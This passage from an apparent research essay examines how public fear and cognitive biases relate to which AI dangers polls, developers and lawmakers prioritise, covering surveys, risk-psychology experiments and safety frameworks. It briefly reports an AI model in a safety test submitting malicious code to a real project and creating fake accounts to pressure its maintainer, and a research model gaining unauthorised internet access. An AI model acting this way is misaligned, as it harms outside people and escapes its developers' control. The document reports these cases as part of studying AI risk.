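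People's answers also depend heavily on the options a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Public concern had not fallen between the two polls, so the difference probably arose because many people who will agree to a pause choose something milder when it is offered.

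A better test would include a sacrifice that people would notice, such as higher taxes, a delay to a medical treatment or fewer checks on some other danger. The Associated Press survey comes a little closer because it covers competing goals. Far more people rated human control as highly important than gave that rating to innovation or competition with China. But they rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important without giving anything up.

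Polls that make people choose among AI dangers are rarer still. In June 2026, AIPI (2026), an American advocacy group, asked about government tests of new AI models and described them as covering "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses". People who support such tests because they fear cyberattacks give the same answer as people who fear bioweapons.

Misuse by people and harm by autonomous agents are distinct dangers, but asking people to choose between them does not separate fear of mass-casualty scenarios from fear of everyday ones. Misuse covers a biological attack and also, for a respondent who takes "harm to humanity" loosely, scams and fake videos. Still, the result shows that machines acting by themselves were not most people's first concern, even though that scenario should score highest on both dread and unknown risk.

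Less direct evidence points the same way. The polling company Public First found that unemployment was the AI risk most familiar to Americans, and misinformation worried them most. In August 2025 the pollster Civiqs (2025) asked people to explain in their own words why AI was unsafe, and the main reason they gave was inaccurate information. But open questions can miss concerns that people don't think of unprompted, as happened with concern for future generations in the early psychometric research. People may have left out a biological attack only because it didn't occur to them.

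A YouGov survey avoids that problem by giving respondents a list, although its questions are about what AI should be allowed to do, not what is most dangerous. In *Acceptability of AI Uses poll results*, 81% rejected and 7% accepted AI that provides instructions for making weapons. Even more people rejected instructions for making illegal drugs (87%) and AI that encourages self-harm (88%). In a country where many people own guns, respondents may have been more likely to think of a rifle than a virus when they read "weapons", so the figure for biological weapons could well be higher.

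On this evidence, Americans take mass-casualty scenarios seriously but do not clearly put them first. They worry at least as much about jobs, misinformation and what other people will do with AI. The evidence is weaker for biological attack than for extinction, because pollsters have asked about extinction by name but have nearly always grouped biological weapons into a broader category. A single survey could settle much of this by describing perhaps eight AI dangers in equally plain words, asking each respondent to divide a fixed testing budget among them, and asking separately how likely and how bad each one seemed.

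## Why do some AI scenarios come to mind more readily than others?

People may overrate a danger that comes to mind easily. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the *availability heuristic*. The shortcut usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency, such as a film or a week of headlines, makes examples easy to recall.

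### Guessing what kills people

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans about 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. In one experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs of causes, picked the one they thought killed more people and estimated how many times more. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked stroke. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

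Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, in alternate months over a year. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) compared these counts with the estimates. The table gives some of the figures.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths reported, Oregon paper | Deaths reported, Massachusetts paper |
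|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 564 | 36 | 25 |
| Floods | 205 | 736 | 4 | 10 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 506 | 1 | 0 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 | 278 | 208 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 | 0 | 1 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 88,879 | 715 | 596 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 | 12 | 4 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 88,838 | 111 | 87 |

People's estimates were too high for most rare causes of death and too low for common ones, even when the cause was not dramatic. They put measles at 168 deaths a year, when it killed about five. To separate this bias from any effect of drama, Lichtenstein and her co-authors drew a curve through the typical guess at each level of frequency and looked at which causes lay above or below it. One group's estimate for homicide was about twice what the curve predicted, and its estimate for diabetes was about a third. Most causes well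 above the curve were sensational, and most of those well below it were undramatic. Lightning was an exception, a dramatic cause that people underestimated.

The newspapers had a similar slant. Disease killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. With actual frequency held constant, the correlation between people's estimates and the deaths reported was 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. Slovic and his co-authors noted that this doesn't prove newspapers shape people's estimates, because editors may print what readers already think important.

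People were also confident in their mistakes. In a follow-up, 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide is more common. Lichtenstein's team told another group about the biases and asked people to avoid them, but the group's estimates did not improve.

Sensational news may not make people overestimate sensational deaths, although textbooks have said for decades that it does. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalyzed the original American data with two later data sets, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media gave dramatic causes too much coverage for the number of deaths, but only the American participants overestimated those causes relative to quiet ones. The combined data favoured no such bias by between five and seven to one. People's estimates followed the number of cases they could recall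 among people they knew, which suggests that they discount what they see in the news.

News coverage of causes of death is still out of proportion to how many people they kill. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) describes a comparison of American deaths with coverage by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicide and drug overdoses got heavy coverage, while heart disease got little.

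If people rely on cases among people they know, everyday AI dangers come to mind more readily. Someone may know a person who lost work to AI or was tricked by a cloned voice into sending money, but nobody knows anyone who died in an AI-assisted biological attack. That would fit the polls in which Americans worry about jobs and misinformation at least as much as about catastrophe. However, Pachur studied estimates of yearly deaths, and human extinction has no yearly frequency to estimate. He also leaves open whether the media affect how risky a technology seems, which is closer to what AI surveys measure.

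### Paying to avoid a shock

*Probability neglect* means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is. In the standard demonstration, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For some the bad outcome was losing $20, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Each person considered either a 1% or a 99% chance. The table gives the median payments.

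| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. People offered 70 times that. They also overpaid to avoid a small chance of losing money, but by much less.

In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that strong emotion crowds out attention to probability. They asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question only mentioned cancer, Harvard students offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of one in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of one in a million. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $250 and $211 respectively. The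 groups were tiny, some with fewer than 20 people. Even with the plain description, a tenfold difference in risk led to only a fourfold difference in payment, possibly because the word "cancer" was frightening enough by itself.

Other experiments cast doubt on the role of emotion. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), researchers gave people real electric shocks and found that participants weighted probabilities much as people do when they could lose money. *Valuing Money and Things* offers a simpler explanation for the original result. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock has no number to multiply, so they respond less to probability whenever the outcome is not money, whether or not it frightens them.

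Nobody in the 2001 experiment saw both probabilities, so nobody could notice that one was 99 times the other. People who rank AI dangers compare them directly, which may make them more careful. A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that the experimenters told people the exact probability. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so it is hard to show that someone who fears one is neglecting its probability rather than judging it to be likely.

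### How a worry spreads

People's fears also depend on what others say. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the *availability cascade*, in which a belief seems more plausible the more people express it, and more people express it because it seems plausible. Suppose a news site reports that a chatbot helped someone grow a dangerous bacterium. A cascade could then develop like this:

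1. The story makes the danger easy to imagine, so some readers think it more likely and talk about it.
2. Other people know little about the subject and take this talk as evidence. Their own concern then becomes evidence for the next person.
3. People with doubts keep quiet, because they don't want to look ignorant or callous.
4. Journalists and politicians see widespread concern and respond with more stories and hearings, which make the danger even easier to imagine.

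Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately start or feed an availability cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They may be campaigners, companies or officials, and they may be sincere. A cascade can make a belief look better supported than it is, since a thousand people may be repeating the same report. The report could still be true. Cascades can also spread complacency, because people who take a danger seriously have a reason to keep quiet if others laugh at it.

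*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives a broader account of how a small event can have large effects. In the first stage it describes, information about the event passes through "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. Each station drops some of the information and emphasises or adds to the rest. Concern tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts disagree in public, or when the story is dramatic or carries strong associations, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear power.

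In the second stage, people interpret the information using mental shortcuts, their own values and cues from the groups they belong to. They consider what the event implies about future danger, and may come to avoid a place or product altogether. Their reactions can lead to further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits, new rules and distrust, which can reach companies that had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

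Public concern can influence which risks assessors study. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide used on soil and grain. People were anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. The public then heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air. AI assessors could reinforce public concern about biological weapons in the same way if that concern leads them to publish mostly tests for biological weapons, and people then hear mainly about those tests.

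The opposite process is *attenuation*, in which a serious risk attracts little concern. Kasperson and colleagues' examples are smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon in homes and aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen, in peanut butter. They add that people need some attenuation to cope with the many risks they meet every day. Several AI dangers seem likely to be attenuated. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms people one at a time, and a relative may blame the illness rather than the advice. Biased decisions by AI also go largely unseen, and reporters have little to photograph in either case.

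The framework is more useful for organising explanations after the event than for making predictions. The paper that introduced it described it as fledgling and left it to later research to test whether it could predict public reactions. The paper also rejected the distinction between "true" and "distorted" risk. This makes attenuation hard to identify, because saying that people give too little attention to radon requires a measure of its danger that doesn't depend on their attention.

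### Three Mile Island

The *signal value* of an event is what it seems to reveal about future danger, beyond the harm it did. The standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically but still needed cooling, and a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

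Two days later the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and well over 100,000 people left the area. There were also reports that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and release radioactive material, but the reactor did not contain enough oxygen for an explosion. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear power station, had opened less than two weeks before the accident, so many people already had a picture of what might happen next.

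The containment building at Three Mile Island held nearly all the radioactive material. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the release was unlikely to kill anyone, yet few accidents in American history had cost society so much. The accident devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter rules, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. Operators elsewhere shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running one. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports that Sunstein and Zeckhauser see the 30-year halt in building new American nuclear plants as an overreaction to the accident. But Slovic and colleagues point out that public opposition was causing costly delays before 1979, so the accident can't be the only cause of the decline.

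A train crash that kills many people may cause less alarm than the reactor accident did, because people believe they understand trains and don't expect one crash to mean that more will follow. Few people felt they understood reactors, and the accident suggested to them that the experts didn't either. There was some truth in this, since the operators had repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room. But this didn't mean that the next accident would kill thousands. Some people took the accident as proof that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, and others took it as proof that the safety systems worked.

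AI has had no accident with consequences like these, but two events in 2026 could have high signal value. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Both events would add little to a tally of harm, but they suggest that developers can't reliably control what their systems do.

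As with Three Mile Island, people can interpret the July event in opposite ways. The testers had left internet access on and turned off safeguards against cyberattack, so a sceptic can blame the set-up, while a worried person can point out that nobody told the model to attack a stranger's project. Specialists took OpenAI's incident seriously, since the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It is harder to tell whether either event alarmed the public, because no poll seems to have compared opinion just before and just after. Neither involved an evacuation, a countdown to a possible explosion or a place for cameras to film, so the public may have found them less memorable than engineers did.

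### Where images of AI catastrophe come from

Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so people imagine one from other material. For decades, films like *The Terminator* have shown them machines turning on humanity. COVID-19 gave almost everyone a memory of a disease spreading out of control, which helps them imagine a biological attack. But AI's part in such an attack, perhaps answering a series of laboratory questions, is hard to picture vividly. How easily people can imagine the result is therefore a poor guide to how much AI adds to the danger.

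Expert warnings can also make a scenario come to mind more readily. In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, a method of combining genes from different organisms, warned that new organisms might escape from laboratories. According to Slovic and his co-authors, people first praised the scientists for acting responsibly. Then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists came under attack. Reassurance can have the same effect. An engineer who lists all the unlikely ways that buried nuclear waste could leak may leave an audience surprised that so much could go wrong. Similarly, an AI company's report on testing whether its model can help with biological weapons may be the first time a reader has imagined such help, even if the model did badly.

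A warning can also contain good evidence, however, and people who become more worried after hearing it may be right. It is hard to tell whether the evidence persuaded them or the warning just made the danger come to mind more easily, as a survey at Harvard University illustrates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the responses of the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35 minutes and took questions from the audience.

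Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whom the researchers could match across the two surveys, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. Of these people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The average rose by 12 percentage points among those who had known only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

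The audience was unusual. It had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16% average that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which did not include the assumption about companies. The results cover only half of the roughly 180 people who attended. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also an author of the study. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The ranges were wide, so a slight change of opinion could move a person up one range and add 20 points to their estimate.

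The results fit the availability heuristic, because newcomers had the fewest images of AI catastrophe beforehand and their views shifted the most. But they had also heard the fewest arguments, so the same pattern would appear if they had learned something and reasonably changed their minds. An experiment could give people the same arguments with or without a vivid story and compare how much their views shift.

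### Why people may neglect the worst dangers

The availability heuristic can also make people underestimate a danger. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. They had trouble imagining one that had never happened. People also buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake and less as memories fade.

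Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, calls the neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". Societies can learn to manage common problems by trial and error, but they have no experience of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a large enough one may leave no survivors to learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, argued in 2008 that people who regularly cope with small hazards come to treat them as an upper limit on how bad things can get. He concluded that we should not expect past experience to prepare people for extinction.

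Experts can also overlook what is not in front of them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked them to divide 100 failures among the causes shown and "all other problems". Those who saw the full diagram put about 8 failures under "other". A second group, whose diagram left out the starter, the ignition and mischief such as vandalism, should have put about 47 there but put only 14. Experienced mechanics who saw the shortened diagram put 22 under "other" when they should have put 44. A list of AI risk domains could likewise make the dangers it leaves out seem negligible to the people who use it. How the list divides dangers matters as well. People blamed the same car problems for about 30% more of the failures when the diagram showed them as two branches instead of one.

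Slovic has also written about *psychic numbing*, the failure of feeling to grow with the number of victims. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 when they read about one hungry girl in Mali, but $1.14 when they read statistics about millions of hungry people. In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich found something similar when they asked people what they would donate to save either one panda or four. People offered more for four when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for either number when they saw pictures. Numbing may explain why the German public rated the destruction of humanity so mildly.

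Probability neglect and psychic numbing push judgements about catastrophe in opposite directions. Suppose faulty medical advice from AI is certain to kill 10,000 people next year, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a billion. The attack's expected harm is a million deaths, 100 times that of the advice. The table shows how much weight different people would give the attack.

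| How someone judges the two dangers | Weight on the attack, if the advice counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| Counts both deaths and probability | 100 |
| Counts deaths but ignores probability | 100,000 |
| Counts probability but feels the same about both death tolls | 0.001 |
| Ignores probability and feels the same about both death tolls | 1 |

Together, the two errors would make this person give the attack far too little weight. If the attack were smaller or less likely, the same errors would make them give it too much. Real people are probably less extreme, and they may also have seen frightening films or be unable to imagine anything worse than the last pandemic. The theory doesn't specify how strong each influence is, so it can't show whether people overrate or underrate an AI catastrophe. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's judgements with an independent estimate of the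 danger, and AI experts still disagree widely about what that estimate should be.

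## Does fear explain why developers and governments test for mass-casualty AI risks?

Fear probably explains only a small part of why AI companies and lawmakers concentrate on a short list of extreme dangers. They could have arrived at most of that list just by looking for harms that would be enormous, that better AI makes more likely, and that someone can test for in advance. Dread may have changed some of their choices, but this is hard to establish because the qualities that make people dread a hazard are also among the official reasons for assessing it.

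### Which dangers are on the lists

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they set out the dangerous abilities they look for in new models and what they plan to do if they find them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
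- A model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- A model that people rely on heavily, and that has access to sensitive systems, could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- A model could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

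Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and does not tie it to a number of deaths. Of the fields in the last threshold, it currently tests only AI research. It expects models to be good at this research, and faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats. It also calls AI research "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains".

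Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (people could not already do the same harm without advanced AI) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also studies several other dangers, including nuclear weapons, but sets no thresholds for them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is revising the framework, so the list may change.

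The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a longer list of abilities that includes harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The company chooses these abilities by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess four "systemic risks", which are loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and must also look for others. A systemic risk must come specifically from the most capable models, significantly affect the European market and be able to spread widely. The case for including a risk is stronger if it unfolds quickly, is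 irreversible, has knock-on effects or lets a few people do great harm.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Lawmakers defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the dangers listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

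| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | no | studied only | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattack | no | yes | yes | yes | if AI acts without real human oversight |
| Automated AI research | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Loss of control or sabotage by AI | yes | studied only | yes | yes | yes |
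| Manipulation on a large scale | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only dangers on all five lists, and none of the lists includes job losses, biased decisions or bad medical advice. The severity threshold ranges from 50 casualties in California to thousands at OpenAI and a pandemic in one of Anthropic's.

The definition in the California law covers only harm from a "single incident." It therefore excludes a chatbot whose bad advice kills 100 people in 100 separate incidents, but includes a model that gives expert help to someone who kills 51 people with a nerve agent. Lawmakers may have wanted above all to prevent large disasters, or they may have chosen this wording because courts can easily identify a single incident.

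Public concern is not one of these criteria, but several of them describe what people dread. A hazard that is severe, irreversible and able to kill many people at once would score high on the dread factor, and one that is "net new" would score high on newness. Even people who felt no fear would choose frightening dangers if they applied these criteria, so the presence of dreaded dangers on the lists can't show that dread put them there. Testing that requires cases where dread and the criteria would lead to different choices.

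### How much work each danger gets

No major developer publishes its assessment budget or staff numbers by risk domain, and outsiders can't always tell whether a team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment (AI acting against the goals of the people who design or use it) runs from page 17 to at least page 83 of 186. Page counts are a very rough measure of work, but biological weapons, the danger on every list, don't seem to be taking all of the company's attention.

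Published benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models, are spread across topics very differently. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Matteo Prandi and colleagues used an AI model to sort about 195,000 benchmark questions by the abilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's rules. More than half were about a model's tendency to make things up. None were about a model evading human oversight, copying itself or developing AI on its own.

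These figures cover only tests that anyone can download, so they leave out much of what developers and governments do in private. Counting questions also overstates the importance of cheap tests, since a thousand multiple-choice questions about historical facts may cost less than one laboratory trial of whether a model helps beginners grow a virus. Still, the public tests focus heavily on everyday failures, which is evidence against the view that AI researchers as a whole neglect such failures for the sake of disasters.

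Companies also assess everyday misuse outside their frameworks. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) covers influence operations, surveillance and high-risk uses in health and finance. For its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company examined real cases of abuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tried to measure how much AI had increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm.

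That division of labour makes sense. If criminals use a model for scams, the company can study the early cases and improve its defences. Testing before release is most valuable for harms too large to learn from afterwards, such as a pandemic, while monitoring may be the better way to assess more common dangers. Comparing only release tests therefore overstates the imbalance between domains.

### Rival explanations

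Dread is one of several possible reasons for the lists, and the others would leave different traces.

| Possible main reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Dread among the public | The lists match public fears and change with them |
| Dread among staff | The most dreaded dangers come first, even where AI adds little to them |
| Expected harm, mostly from rare disasters | Dangers with similar chances of catastrophe get similar attention |
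| Ease of testing | Companies omit large dangers that they can't test for in a model |
| Habits from national security | The lists copy older categories of threat, even where these fit AI badly |
| Liability and reputation | Companies concentrate on harms that bring lawsuits and bad press |

Public fear explains the companies' lists poorly. Americans worry about jobs and misinformation at least as much as about catastrophe, yet no framework has a threshold for job losses. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, covered persuasion, which is close to misinformation, but the company dropped it as a tracked category in 2025 and left it to other policies. A company that followed public worry would have kept it. The timing is wrong too, because Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026), three years before the poll in which nearly three-quarters of Americans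 were concerned about human survival. Anthropic's stated reasons for later changes are mostly clearer wording, a closer match to the threat and experience with the tests.

Public dread could still influence the lists indirectly, even if no one consults a poll. An executive or a senator may expect an attack with a pathogen to cause far more outrage than the same number of scattered deaths from bad advice, and plan accordingly.

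Dread among staff is a more plausible explanation, since people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to look for work preventing it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, but safety researchers averaged 1.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and about 90% of the people Field contacted did not reply.

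In the same survey, the least concerned experts knew the least about ideas from safety research. That fits poorly with the theory that AI frightens people because it is unfamiliar. But worried people may also read more about what worries them, so the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the concern came first.

Fear and knowledge are hard to separate in the case of Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began his career as a biologist and was working on AI risks by 2016. His examples of what can go wrong include cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. A biologist may fear biological weapons more than other people do, or may know more about how someone could make one.

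Nuclear weapons are a better test of whether fear explains these choices, because people dread them intensely but AI probably adds little to the danger. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot can't supply. If staff chose dangers by dread, nuclear weapons should be near the top of every list. Yet OpenAI only studies them, and Anthropic, which once had a threshold covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, now has thresholds only for chemical and biological ones. Both companies seem to have considered how much AI adds to the expected harm.

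Lawmakers in California and Europe grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, as did Google DeepMind. Armed forces and emergency planners have long used the same grouping, abbreviated as CBRN, and habit is the most likely reason AI rules do too. Governments have also narrowed their own testing towards security. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This choice may be efficient as well as habitual, because security agencies have secret knowledge about weapons that companies lack. But habit can't explain why companies test for automated AI research, a threat the older categories don't include.

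Cyberattack became more prominent at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons: a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might cross the highest threshold for cyberattack. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did cross it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

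We would expect OpenAI to pay more attention to cyberattack if it was responding to a higher probability of harm. But the Hugging Face incident must have been vivid for the people who dealt with it, so the availability heuristic could explain part of the response. The two explanations would have been easier to tell apart if the test results had arrived in a month without an incident.

Many risks are left out because they are hard to test. A company can ask a model to plan the synthesis of a toxin and have a chemist grade the answer. It can't use a test like this to learn whether AI will concentrate wealth in a few hands, because that depends on markets, laws and elections. OpenAI lists measurability as a criterion, and Anthropic cites it as one reason for starting with AI research.

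But testability can't be the main reason for what is on the lists, because companies could easily test for biased loan decisions and don't set thresholds for them. Anthropic has also kept assessing automated AI research as the tests have become less useful, when a company that cared mainly about measurement would have moved on to something easier to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart.

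Liability would push companies towards different dangers. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides since 2025, but there has not yet been an AI-assisted pandemic to sue over. A disaster on that scale could also cost far more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies less reason to prevent it. OpenAI does respond to everyday harms, and in October 2026 it announced new protections for teenagers on its *Safety* news page. This work is mostly separate from the framework, as one would expect if liability drives the protections for teenagers and something else drives the tests for weapons.

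Reputation is harder to rule out, because a company looks responsible when it tests for terrible things, though it can also look careless. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, up to April 2026, that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. A desire for admiration does not easily explain that disclosure, unless the company thought someone else would reveal the lapse. Since January 2026, large developers have also had a simpler reason to maintain their frameworks, because SB 53 requires them.

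### What 272 experts thought was most dangerous

If expected harm explains the lists, independent experts should rate the same dangers worst. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of this. It consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

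Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years without extra precautions. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most slight irregularities |
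| 2. Minor | serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | global collapse of democracy |

The mean severity of a risk is the average of the severity levels, weighted by these probabilities. If an expert assigns 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points to levels 1 to 5, the mean severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.45, which is close to the highest scores in the study.

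| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking and self-copying, whether they cause harm through misuse or by accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only errors that AI systems make or spread inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation was a separate item.

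The five have nearly the same mean severity. An assessor who trusted these scores would worry about power centralization and false information as much as about weapons and cyberattacks. Developers' frameworks have no thresholds for power centralization or false information, although Anthropic mentions disruption of the global balance of power when it explains why automated research matters.

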